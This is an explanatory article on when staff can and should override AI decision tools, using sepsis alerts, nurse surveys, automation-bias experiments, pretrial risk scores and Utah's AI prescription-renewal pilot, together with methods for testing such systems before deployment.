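Letting staff overrule a system when they know something it doesn't can improve decisions, but only if they are able to do so on an ordinary shift. A working staff override depends on four conditions:

- **Permission:** the employer's rules let the person dealing with the case set the output aside.
- **Time:** that person can look at the case properly before the action goes ahead.
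- **Information:** they know enough about the case, and about what produced the output, to tell whether it is wrong.
- **Freedom from penalty:** a reasonable override does not put their job at risk, even if it turns out badly.

Full authority to refuse an alert is of little use to a nurse who has thirty seconds to decide, and even with plenty of time she may comply if she expects to be punished for a mistake.

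### Melissa Beebe's sepsis alert

Melissa Beebe, the UC Davis nurse, believed she needed a physician's approval to override the sepsis alert for her leukaemia patient. Becker's Hospital Review reports that she also thought she could be disciplined if she overrode it and was wrong. She drew the patient's blood, although this could expose him to infection and add to his costs. The test was negative for sepsis.

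Beebe said she did not have permission to override the system and could be penalised for doing so. She also lacked information about such alerts: "I can't know why," she said. "I just have to do it."

UC Davis described its rules differently, saying that protocols such as taking blood after a sepsis alert are recommended, not required, and that nurses face no discipline for an override unless it is "blatantly against standards of care". It said a nurse who feels strongly that a protocol does not suit her patient should use her judgement and contact the physician.

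Both accounts may be sincere, because nurses often learn a rule from colleagues and supervisors without reading the policy. But a right to override does not help a patient if the nurse has never heard of it. Under the hospital's version, the nurse is supposed to contact the physician, but it is also unclear whether she may hold off while she waits for an answer.

The hospital may have been right to want the blood test even though it came back negative. Most sepsis alerts are false even when the model is fairly good, but leukaemia weakens the immune system, so a missed infection could have killed this patient quickly. A blood test does little harm, whereas the fluids that Adam Hart refused to give could have done much more. A hospital can therefore reasonably require a doctor's agreement before a nurse skips a test, while letting nurses withhold a treatment that might harm the patient directly.

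Fear of discipline pushes staff towards compliance. A nurse who follows a protocol and harms a patient can cite the protocol in her defence, but one who overrides it and is wrong can cite only her own judgement. Clinicians quoted by Becker's warned that staff who are penalised for overriding the software will rely on it more.

Following the software may not protect staff either. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* argues that the usual arrangement in healthcare can reduce a clinician to a "sense check" on the AI while leaving them legally responsible for the result. A hospital can promise not to discipline staff for good-faith overrides, but a patient can still sue.

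### What the nurses' union found

National Nurses United, the largest union of registered nurses in the United States, surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Two of its questions bear directly on overrides:

| Where the nurse works | What the nurse cannot do | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Facilities with devices that capture images or sound from patients | Change the software's assessments, such as pain scores | 29% |
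| Facilities that score patients' likely outcomes, complications or readiness for discharge | Modify the score to reflect clinical judgement | 40% |

Half of respondents said their employer used software to work out how ill patients were and how much nursing they would need. Of those nurses, 69% said the result did not match their own assessment. The union points out that these systems depend on nurses entering information as they work, which is rarely possible on an understaffed ward. A shortage of nurses can therefore make patients appear less ill, and the ward may then be given too few nurses again.

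The survey cannot show how common these problems are among American nurses. All respondents belonged to a union that was calling for a pause in the use of AI in healthcare, and nurses with a complaint had more reason to respond. The union's announcement omits the response rate and how the union chose whom to survey. It also omits the number of respondents from each type of facility, so the 29% and 40% may be based on far fewer than 2,300 nurses.

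Later accounts have made the findings sound broader. *Risky Business*, an article in the magazine of the union National Nurses United, gives the 29% without mentioning that it applies only to certain facilities. Nogueira and Gleason write in *AI is making nurses second-guess their expertise* that most nurses cannot override the algorithm, but both figures are below half.

Staff who cannot change a score may still be free not to act on it. A hospital may have good reason to lock a predicted risk, because later checks could not show how accurate the model was if staff had edited its predictions. It can still let a nurse record her disagreement beside the score and decline to give the treatment based on it.

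An earlier survey by the same union asked more directly about permission. Becker's reports that 24% of 1,042 nurses said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interests. Of those roughly 250 nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 31% said they could not, and 34% said they needed permission from a doctor or supervisor. The survey has the same sampling problems, but the answers suggest that Beebe's understanding of her position was not unusual among members who had faced such a conflict.

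### Do professionals notice bad advice?

Permission to override a system is of little use to someone who doesn't realise that its output is wrong. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the sepsis cases. The experiment grew out of research on software that suggests drug doses, which the University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes.

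The researchers put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart, working monitors and a nurse played by one of the team. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the doctor chose doses of fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure, saw a recommendation and then chose again. The researchers had written the recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. They also asked whether the doctor would stop a machine that was about to carry out the recommendation.

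Doctors stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations (about 63 of 76), but also 29% of the safe ones (about 44 of 152). The first figure rises to 92% if it includes cases where doctors asked for a senior opinion, assuming the senior colleague would have rejected the dose.

Doctors would probably find it harder to override unsafe advice on a real ward. Those in the study had no time pressure, and the researchers had told them that nobody had yet tested the system on live patients, which may have made them more suspicious. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that the extreme doses they used could have made unsafe advice easier to spot.

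In half of the unsafe cases, the nurse then tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind. Two doctors, both junior, accepted a dose they had just said they would stop. That is only two out of 38, but a nurse has no authority over a doctor. Pressure from a charge nurse or a consultant might well have persuaded more of them.

Radiologists did much worse in the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. *Augmentation or erosion?* gives the share of mammograms they classified correctly:

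| Radiologists' experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The suggestions came from an invented system. The first ten were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. A wrong mammogram category can look more plausible than an extreme drug dose. The intensive care doctors had also committed to a dose before seeing the advice. Either difference could explain much of the gap between the two experiments, so a hospital can't assume that its own staff would catch errors at the rate found in either one.

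Training in AI does not remove the problem. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour AI course worked through six fictitious cases. They could consult ChatGPT if they wished, and about 70% did. The researchers inserted serious errors into the suggestions shown to one group, which scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. According to the preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, the trial ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025.

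The other group in that trial received error-free suggestions, so the comparison does not show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 health professionals, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, also measured accuracy without advice. Correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, while incorrect advice pushed accuracy significantly below that baseline. The same review reports that people defer more when an output is harder to check, which is a reason to worry about unexplained alerts on a busy ward.

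Staff who rarely decide for themselves may also lose the skill to notice errors, or never acquire it. Jeff Breslin, a vice president of National Nurses United who has trained nurses in Michigan for many years, told the Wall Street Journal that newer nurses often trust the algorithm over their own observations. Ordinary inexperience, rather than the software, might explain what he has seen. A hospital could find out by testing how well nurses assess patients before the software arrives, then testing the same nurses without it a year or two later.

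### Judges override more freely

Many American judges deciding whether to release a defendant before trial see a score that estimates how likely the defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on these tools and concludes that the evidence "does not suggest over-reliance". Several studies found that judges frequently depart from the tools' advice, and in one the tool's influence fell over time.

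In the first randomised field trial, which involved 1,891 cases, judges who saw the recommendations of a tool called the Public Safety Assessment followed them 70% of the time. However, their error rates did not differ significantly from those of judges who worked without the tool.

A judge's position differs from Beebe's in ways that match the four conditions. The judge has legal authority to decide, hears from both sides, and does not need a supervisor's approval to depart from a score. Judges still face pressure, since they can be publicly criticised if they release someone marked as high risk who then commits a crime. Even so, the contrast suggests that how far people defer to software depends partly on their job. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi did not carry out a systematic review, and most of their evidence is American, so the comparison with hospitals is only suggestive.

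Staff who are free to override a system do not necessarily do it well. In one study, judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the tool's advice implied, which may reflect prejudice. In another, some judges did better than the algorithm, apparently because they considered aggravating circumstances that it had no information about. Less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address was not a strong predictor of misconduct.

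### How much an override gains

An override corrects some errors and introduces others. If e is the system's error rate, c is the share of its errors that staff catch, and f is the share of its correct outputs that they wrongly reject, then:

total error = e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × f

Suppose a system errs in 8% of cases, and staff catch 60% of those errors but wrongly reject 5% of correct outputs. In 1,000 cases, the system makes 80 errors, of which staff correct 48 and miss 32. They also wrongly reject 46 of the 920 correct outputs. This leaves 78 errors, so staff review reduces the error rate only from 8% to 7.8%.

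Small changes in the assumptions matter a good deal:

| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 60% | 5% | 7.8% |
| 8% | 60% | 2% | 5.0% |
| 8% | 90% | 5% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 60% | 5% | 12.0% |
| 2% | 60% | 5% | 5.7% |

If staff catch 60% of a system's errors (c) and wrongly reject 5% of its correct outputs (f), their overrides reduce total errors only if the system is wrong more than about 7.7% of the time (f / (c + f)). If a vendor improves the software so that it errs in 2% of cases, overrides by the same staff nearly triple the error rate. Cutting wrongful rejections from 5% to 2% helps more here than raising the catch rate from 60% to 90%, because the system produces far more correct outputs than errors.

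False alarms tend to make staff wrongly reject more alerts. Nogueira and Gleason describe Maria, a home-care nurse whose tablet flagged a patient with heart failure because he had gained three pounds and his blood pressure was up. She hurried over and found him cheerful after a family meal. She counted this as her third false alarm in a month, and she has started to delay her response to alerts. This alert may have been false, but sudden weight gain is a standard warning sign of fluid retention in heart failure, and a salty meal can cause that retention. A nurse who cannot be sure afterwards which alerts were false will find it hard to learn which ones to ignore.

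The calculation weights all errors equally, but some usually do more harm than others. Suppose that missing one of the system's errors does ten times as much harm as wrongly rejecting a correct output. Without the override, the 80 errors do 800 units of harm. With it, the 32 missed errors do 320 units and the 46 wrongful rejections do 46, for a total of 366. The override more than halves the harm, even though it only reduces the number of errors from 80 to 78.

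It also assumes that rejecting a correct output always leads to a wrong decision. On that assumption, the rates from the intensive care simulation would turn an 8% error rate into 28%. But a doctor who rejects a safe dose substitutes another, which may be just as safe. The doctors in the simulation chose widely different doses for the same patient before they saw any advice, and nobody knows the best dose for each patient with sepsis. An employer should therefore measure what happens after staff override the system, as well as how often they do so.

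### Helping staff to disagree well

One proposal is to have staff record their own judgement before they see the system's output. This gives them something to compare the output with and lets the employer see who changed their judgement and whether the change was an improvement. All the doctors in the intensive care simulation did this, and they still changed their prescription in 46% of cases after seeing the advice. Since no group skipped the step, the experiment cannot show whether recording a judgement first protected the doctors from undue influence by the advice.

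Recording a judgement first would suit a radiologist or an insurer's reviewer, who already has a case to assess. It suits a sepsis alert much less well, because the nurse often starts to consider sepsis only when the alert appears. She could still examine the patient and note her findings before the software displayed a recommended treatment.

Another proposal is to show the reasons for an alert. Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins, told Scientific American that AI tools need to identify the specific signals that triggered an alert, not just present a score. The evidence that reasons help people catch errors is weak. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) tracked the gaze of 19 doctors in the intensive care simulation, where the screen offered four kinds of explanation. Doctors looked at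 the screen significantly more when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the extra attention went to the recommendation rather than the explanations.

The sample was too small to rule out a real difference in how much the doctors looked at the explanations. They rated the explanations useful, averaging 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type did not match how much they had looked at it. A hospital that asks staff whether they like an explanation may therefore learn little about whether they use it. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* adds that explanations can sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

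Showing the reasons for an alert could still help someone like Beebe, who already thought the alert was wrong. If the screen had shown that an abnormal white cell count triggered it, she could have told the physician that leukaemia explained the count. A short list of the readings behind the alert is probably enough for that purpose, and it is easier to check than an account of how the model works.

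A warning about the particular case may help staff more than an explanation. In a randomised trial with 72 doctors who had AI training, three of the six ChatGPT recommendations contained serious errors. One group also saw the chatbot's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations. The light could still show green for a wrong recommendation if the other models make the same mistake as ChatGPT.

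Employers can also send cases where staff disagree with the system to a second reviewer. In the example with an 8% error rate, staff reject 94 outputs per 1,000, 48 of them rightly. If a second reviewer judged each of those 94 cases correctly 80% of the time, total error would fall from 7.8% to about 5.1%. That is a large gain for reviewing fewer than a tenth of cases, but the 32 errors that staff missed would remain.

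The simulation offers some indirect support. Junior doctors asked for a second opinion in 70% of cases and senior doctors in 28%. Requests were more common after unsafe advice, but doctors still asked in 36% of cases after safe advice, which would keep a senior colleague busy. No senior colleague reviewed the cases, so the experiment does not show how often the second opinion would have been right.

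A different approach makes the nurse's concern part of the score. Researchers at Columbia University built a system called CONCERN, which tracks how often nurses check on a patient and what they write, such as a note that the patient "seems off". Becker's reports that in early results it gave warning 5 to 26 hours earlier than traditional methods. Nogueira and Gleason write that it reduced deaths and time in hospital. Such a score can support a nurse trying to get a doctor's attention. It could also miss patients on a short-staffed ward, if nurses there are too busy to make the additional checks it relies on.

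### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a working override. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively. That person must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse an output in any particular situation, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

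These duties do not yet apply. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses the Act lists as high-risk, which include triage of emergency patients. For AI in regulated products, such as many medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028.

The Act addresses permission and information fairly directly. It does not set a minimum time for reviewing an output, although an overseer with no time could hardly be effective. Article 14 does not protect the overseer from discipline. The Act also does not require the overseer to be the person at the bedside, so a hospital could give the authority to a physician and leave the nurse in much the position that Beebe described. A till that applies a fixed drink limit would probably fall outside the Act, because the Act's definition of AI does not cover simple rules written entirely by people.

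American device rules give staff less protection. The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision support concerns the software, so it does not give nurses a right to refuse their employer's protocol.

National Nurses United has proposed a bill of rights that would let nurses and other clinicians override AI decisions within their scope of practice. The proposal is a bargaining demand with no legal force, but unions can win parts of it by contract. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses push back on healthcare tech* reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals ratified contracts with AI safeguards. The union said these would give nurses a say in how new technology is introduced.

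Giving staff a say in introducing a tool can prevent a bad purchase, but it does not protect a nurse who later disagrees with an alert. She would benefit more from a contract clause that lets her pause a treatment while a doctor reviews it, and that protects her from discipline for doing so if she records a clinical reason. UC Davis says it already disciplines nurses only for blatant departures from standards of care, so it would give up very little by putting that promise in a contract.

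## Testing a system before it replaces a staff decision

Nurses have less need to override a system's alerts if the hospital finds and fixes its faults before launch. American hospitals often have to look for these faults themselves. A regulator must approve new drugs, but Scientific American reports that no single body vets AI tools. Bars that buy self-pour systems also often have to check for faults themselves.

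An employer can start by recording how staff make the decision now and listing what could go wrong. It can then run the system without showing staff its results, test it together with staff, and release it gradually. The early steps take few resources and can reveal failures before the system hurts anyone.

### Recording how staff decide

Someone should sit with staff for several shifts and ask, after each decision, what they noticed and whether they departed from the usual rule. Interviews alone tend to miss the exceptions. A nurse asked how she treats sepsis will probably describe the protocol, and may mention dialysis catheters only when a patient has one.

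Whom the employer asks also matters. Nigam Shah, chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, told Scientific American that he staffed his team with doctors and no nurses until the chief nursing officer objected. He now advises people to "ask nurses first, doctors second".

The employer then compares each cue with what the system receives. Utah has done this for Doctronic's chatbot, which renews prescriptions for long-term conditions in a state pilot. The chatbot questions the patient and looks up which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) describes what a full patient record would add.

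| What may have changed | Full patient record | Chat and pharmacy record |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function is worse | Recent blood results | Only if the patient reports it |
| Blood pressure is now too low | Readings from appointments | Only if the patient reports it |
| A specialist has stopped the drug | Visit notes or discharge summary | The prescription may still look active |
| The patient is pregnant | List of current conditions | The patient may not mention it |

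A test should compare the system with what staff actually do. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on regulating doctors, says every refill requires reassessment and clinical decision-making. The memorandum replies that covering clinicians often work through a queue of requests with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists can already issue some emergency refills from their own records. The two may differ because the board is describing good practice and the memorandum is describing common practice. Neither gives a figure for how closely Utah's doctors review renewals, though a few weeks of observation in ordinary clinics could have supplied one.

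### Listing the hazards

A hazard log lists the ways a system could lead to harm, with the cause of each and the control meant to prevent it. Teams usually also rate how severe and how likely each harm is, and name someone responsible for each control. The table lists three of the memorandum's concerns about drugs in this form, along with two from earlier sections.

| Hazard | Cause | Harm | Control |
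|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot renews a blood thinner for a patient who is bleeding | The patient doesn't connect black stools with the drug | Severe blood loss | Ask about bleeding before every refill and send any "yes" to a physician |
| Chatbot renews a short course of steroids | It treats a one-off prescription as long-term | High blood sugar, weaker bones | Bar the chatbot from renewing short courses |
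| Chatbot renews a diuretic when salt levels are abnormal | Nobody has done a recent blood test | Irregular heartbeat | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first refill |
| Sepsis alert leads to fluids for a dialysis patient | The record doesn't show kidney failure | Fluid in the lungs | Bedside check before any fluid |
| Drunk customer pours with a friend's card | The tap recognises the card, not the person | Injury, alcohol poisoning | Trained marshal at the taps |

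These controls differ in strength. Taking a drug off the list removes the hazard, but a question about bleeding works only if the patient understands it and answers truthfully. Relying on staff to notice a problem should not count as a control until someone has measured how often they do.

The memorandum proposed removing flecainide, a drug for irregular heart rhythms, and adding checks for several others. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the licensing board, says one drug has been removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) says two have been.

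A log with an entry for every type of drug might also have exposed a weakness in the memorandum's argument that access to full records would add only modest safety. That argument rests partly on the claim that the approved list leaves out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memorandum itself says that kidney tests are relevant to metformin, and doctors routinely check thyroid levels in patients who take levothyroxine.

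### Silent trials

In a silent trial, the system scores live cases but staff cannot see the results. The employer should set the alert threshold and the pass marks beforehand, or it will be tempted to choose ones the system already meets. Independent reviewers then decide which cases the system should have flagged. Their review must include at least a random sample of unflagged cases, because checking only the alerts cannot reveal the cases the system missed.

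Two of the 2026 evaluations of Epic's second sepsis model, at Mass General Brigham and Tufts Medicine, were silent, meaning that staff did not see the model's alerts. This let both health systems measure false alerts without interrupting nurses. The model would have produced about eight false alerts for every true one at Mass General Brigham and about six at Tufts. It did better in Mass General Brigham's emergency department than in intensive care, so a hospital with similar results could switch it on in the emergency department only.

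The hospital should also look at results by subgroup. Suppose a model catches 270 of 300 sepsis cases, or 90%. If 30 of the 300 patients have leukaemia and the model catches only 12 of them, its sensitivity is 40% in that group and 96% in everyone else. The hospital should choose the subgroups from its hazard log before it sees any results.

During UC Davis's year with the BioButton, nurses received its alerts while also using the existing monitors, so this was not a silent trial. Once a nurse has seen an alert, nobody can be sure whether she would have spotted the problem without it. If the hospital had hidden the alerts for a few months, it could have compared the time of each alert with the time a nurse first recorded a concern, and published the difference.

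Hiding a system's output from staff during a silent trial creates an ethical problem when the system flags a patient they have missed. A clinician outside the ward can watch for extreme scores and step in, provided the researchers count those cases separately. Researchers also cannot use a silent trial to predict what staff will do once they see the alerts.

### Planting wrong outputs

To find out whether staff catch the system's errors, the employer has to test staff and system together and make some outputs wrong on purpose. The intensive care simulation did this with extreme drug doses. A hospital's test should also include subtler errors, such as a plausible dose calculated for the wrong weight, and cases where the system gives no alert for a sick patient. Staff should know that the test includes errors but not which outputs are wrong.

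Suppose 20 nurses each work through ten simulated patients, and the system gives a wrong output for three of the ten. If the nurses catch 50 of the 60 errors, the catch rate is 83%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 72% to 91%. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because responses by the same nurse are not independent. The other 140 cases show how often nurses reject a correct output.

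Tests that use deliberate errors should be run in a simulation if the errors could lead to treatment. In desk work, the employer can plant errors among real cases if it can stop them before they take effect. Utah could add invented patients to the queue of prescription renewals that physicians review, including one who takes a blood thinner and has reported black stools. If a physician approved that renewal, it would show that the review was not working, and the pharmacy would never receive the prescription.

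Utah does not appear to have reported a test like this. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, an outside team found possible weaknesses when it tried to misuse the chatbot. This exercise tested the software's defences against dishonest patients, but not whether reviewers catch its mistakes.

### Utah's staged release of prescription renewals

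A staged release starts the system on few cases under close supervision, then loosens these limits as results come in. Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot in Utah is the best-documented example of software taking over a clinician's decision in this way. It began in December 2025, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle. The software checks the pharmacy record and asks about side effects, other drugs and recent illness. It then either approves the prescription renewal or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or renew a controlled substance.

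The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out when physicians review the software's decisions. The table compares this agreement with HealthDay's description of a newer Utah pilot, in which software from Nolla Health prescribes eight acne creams and gels.

| When a physician reviews | Doctronic | Nolla Health |
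|---|---|---|
| Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| After it has gone out | Next 1,000 patients | Next 400 patients |
| Monthly sample only | 5–10% of renewals | At least 10% of prescriptions |

Published accounts of the Doctronic stages differ. Becker's reported that physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug, which would be far more demanding than reviewing prescriptions for 250 patients in total. The contract lists 192 drugs, so 250 patients with one request each would average little more than one request per drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will sample 10% of cases in the second stage, but the contract requires physicians to review every decision for the next 1,000 patients.

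The contract's review plan also lacks a pass mark. It lists what Doctronic must measure, including how often physicians agree with the software, but not how much agreement is enough. Utah Department of Commerce officials told the licensing board in a letter, *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), that the company must show "consistent safety" before moving on. Without a number fixed in advance, a state that wants the pilot to succeed could accept almost any result as consistent enough.

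Physician review had not stopped when Fierce Healthcare reported on the pilot about seven months after it began. Every renewal still needed a physician's approval. The first five months' results, also described in TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| Software's decision | First physician's view | Requests |
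|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew (720) | Wanted more information | 65 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician (280) | Thought it overcautious | 87 |

The state also reports that a first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure overstates agreement with the software, because the second physician reviewed only cases that the first had not approved. A second physician might have wanted more information in some of the 655 cases that the first approved. According to the state's slides, physicians agreed with the software as often as with each other, which is a fairer comparison.

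A larger problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the software had gathered. If the software failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient forgot to mention a failing kidney, the physician would not know. The physicians also saw the software's recommendation, which could sway them. For a random sample of patients, a physician could obtain the full record, speak to the patient and decide before seeing the recommendation.

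Doctronic's own physicians reviewed a small sample, and the state has since begun an independent evaluation. At about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, and Doctronic had rated the disagreements between its software and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. This is reassuring about a service in which a physician approves everything, but it is much weaker evidence that the service would be safe without that approval.

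### Objections from physicians and researchers

In April 2026, 11 of the licensing board's 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They had learned of the pilot only after it started, and they warned that patients could stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The state refused the next day because a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

The state's answer was good for the first stage, when a physician approves renewals. A patient in that stage probably faces little more risk than one whose doctor clears a queue of requests at the end of the day. The answer was weaker for the later stages, which were the ones the board feared. Public Citizen, an American consumer group, objected in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that human review would become occasional instead of continuous.

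Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that Utah should have demanded data on refills before launch. Doctronic's only study compared its diagnoses with those of doctors in 500 telehealth consultations, and no independent reviewer had examined it. The company told the state in its proposal that treatment plans matched in 99.2% of those cases. They were urgent care cases, so the figure is weak evidence of how well the system can judge whether a patient should stay on a drug for another three months.

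Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, views the pilot more favourably, crediting it with meaningful safeguards in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (Mello, 2026). TechTarget reports that she also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injured patients, and warned that vendors may extend an accepted tool without the same scrutiny. Doctronic's terms of service had said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and the state's May memorandum proposed deleting that clause.

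Withholding the service would also carry risks. The memorandum cites an estimate that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and some of them may go without medicine while they wait for an appointment. The harm from a bad renewal has to be weighed against the harm from a missed one. Utah says it does not yet have robust evidence that the pilot improves access or health.

The state has changed its approach for newer pilots. Nolla met the licensing board before approval, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Two other companies, August AI and Expect Fitness, need written approval from regulators before they can reduce human oversight. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state has also added outside evaluators. Written approval is better than a patient count alone, because reaching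 the 250th patient does not show that the first 249 were safe. It would be better still if the regulators published the results they required.

### What a test with no missed cases proves

Suppose a silent trial includes 300 patients with sepsis and the system catches them all. The true miss rate may still be above zero. If it is p, the chance of seeing no misses among n true cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

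p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a system misses none of 300 true cases in a test, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is 0.99%, because a system with a higher miss rate would have had less than a 5% chance of missing none. Dividing 3 by the number of true cases gives nearly the same bound. With 30 true cases and no misses, the bound is about 10%, so a small test with no misses is weak evidence of a low miss rate.

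The 300 must be true cases, and finding them takes many more patients or customers:

| Setting | Share who are true cases | People to observe |
|---|---|---|
| Ward where 10% of patients have sepsis | 10% | 3,000 |
| Bar where 5% of customers are drunk | 5% | 6,000 |
| Clinic where 1% of patients have the condition | 1% | 30,000 |

These figures are averages, so a trial that stopped at 6,000 customers would have about an even chance of falling short of 300 true cases. Planning for about 6,600 makes a shortfall unlikely. Someone also has to determine, without relying on the system, whether each person is a true case. In a bar, that means having trained observers watch thousands of customers. A hospital that wants the same assurance about leukaemia patients needs 300 sepsis cases among those patients alone, which may take years or require several hospitals.

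No current sepsis score would pass such a test. If a model detected 180 of the 300 sepsis cases, its sensitivity would be 60%, give or take about 5.5 percentage points. A hospital using it would need nurses to find the rest.

By the same formula, Utah's first stage could prove little. If the software approved 180 of 250 requests (72%) and none of those approvals were harmful, the true rate of harmful approvals could still be as high as 1.7%. After another 1,000 patients with no harmful approvals, the upper bound would fall to about 0.3%, or three harmful renewals in every 1,000. These figures assume that later cases resemble the tested ones and that reviewers recognise every error.

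### A proposed test for self-pour bars

Researchers do not appear to have published a test of a self-pour venue in which actors pretend to be drunk, so the following design is a proposal. It adapts the method researchers use in ordinary bars, but focuses on the points where a self-pour customer still meets staff and the long gaps between those encounters.

The actors stay sober and follow a script while a nearby observer records what happens. They do not drink anything they pour. The venue's owner and the licensing authority agree to the visits in advance, but staff do not know the dates. The actors make each type of visit 30 times, spread across quiet afternoons and busy weekend nights.

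| Visit | Pass mark |
|---|---|
| Actor arrives slurring and swaying, and asks for a card | Staff refuse in at least 27 visits |
| Actor gets a card while acting sober, then returns for a top-up acting drunk | Staff refuse in at least 27 visits |
| Actor begins to stumble at the taps while the card still has credit | Staff step in within five minutes in at least 27 visits |
| Companion hands a card to an actor who is plainly drunk | Staff step in within five minutes in at least 27 visits |
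| Sober customer with a limp or a speech impediment asks for a card | Staff serve the customer in at least 27 visits |

If staff refuse 27 of 30 actors, the venue can be 95% confident that their true refusal rate is at least 76%. That is close to the best rate actor studies have found in conventional bars, so it seems a reasonable minimum for a venue that wants to replace bartenders.

The two visits at the taps matter most, because the card would let the actor keep pouring. A venue that passes at the counter but fails at the taps should lower its volume limit or add a marshal, then repeat the test. The last type of visit checks that staff are not passing the test by refusing everyone who looks unsteady. It should involve people who really have these conditions, and they should give consent and be paid.

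A chain could also send the same actors to its conventional bars. If those bars refused the actors on 80% of visits, the chain would need about 200 visits to each kind of bar to show that the refusal rate at self-pour bars was no more than 10 percentage points lower. That is too many for one bar but feasible for a large chain or a regulator.

### Writing a safety case

Test results are easier to judge when someone states what they are meant to prove. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. A full case contains many claims. The example below covers one claim about a hospital's sepsis alert, using invented evidence.

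The claim is that a sepsis alert on this hospital's adult wards will not lead staff to give a full dose of fluid to a patient whose kidneys have failed.

The alert can only call a nurse to the bedside. Before anyone gives fluid, the nurse must check whether the patient is on dialysis or has kidney failure. If either is true, staff must wait for a doctor before giving fluid, and the doctor must arrive within ten minutes.

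**Evidence:**

- In 500 trial alerts, the software never created a fluid order.
- In simulations, nurses stopped the fluid for 58 of 60 patients with kidney failure.
- In 50 unannounced drills, a doctor arrived within ten minutes 47 times. All three late arrivals were at night.

The evidence does not support the claim. Two misses in 60 are compatible with a true miss rate of about 10%, so the hospital cannot say that harm "will not" happen. It could add a software check for known kidney disease and name a second doctor for nights, then test both again. The claim also covers only unsafe fluids. The hospital needs another claim about patients the alert misses, because staff may feel reassured when no alert appears.

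### Clinical safety standards

England's National Health Service (NHS) requires much of this work. Its standard DCB0129 applies to companies that make health software, and DCB0160 applies to organisations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, a safety case and a clinical safety officer, who must be a registered clinician trained in managing risk.

American device rules leave a gap between how a company intends its system to be used and what a hospital orders its staff to do with it. Having two standards helps to close that gap. DCB0160 requires the hospital to assess the risks of its own use, including any rule that nurses must act on an alert, so it cannot simply rely on the company's safety case.

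Neither standard was designed around machine learning. The University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) helps fill that gap. Developers using it build a safety argument in six stages, covering scope, safety requirements, data, model training, verification and deployment. The developer of a sepsis system would have to show, for example, that the training data included enough patients with leukaemia. AMLAS concentrates on the model, so the hospital still needs its own evidence about nurses, protocols and night cover.

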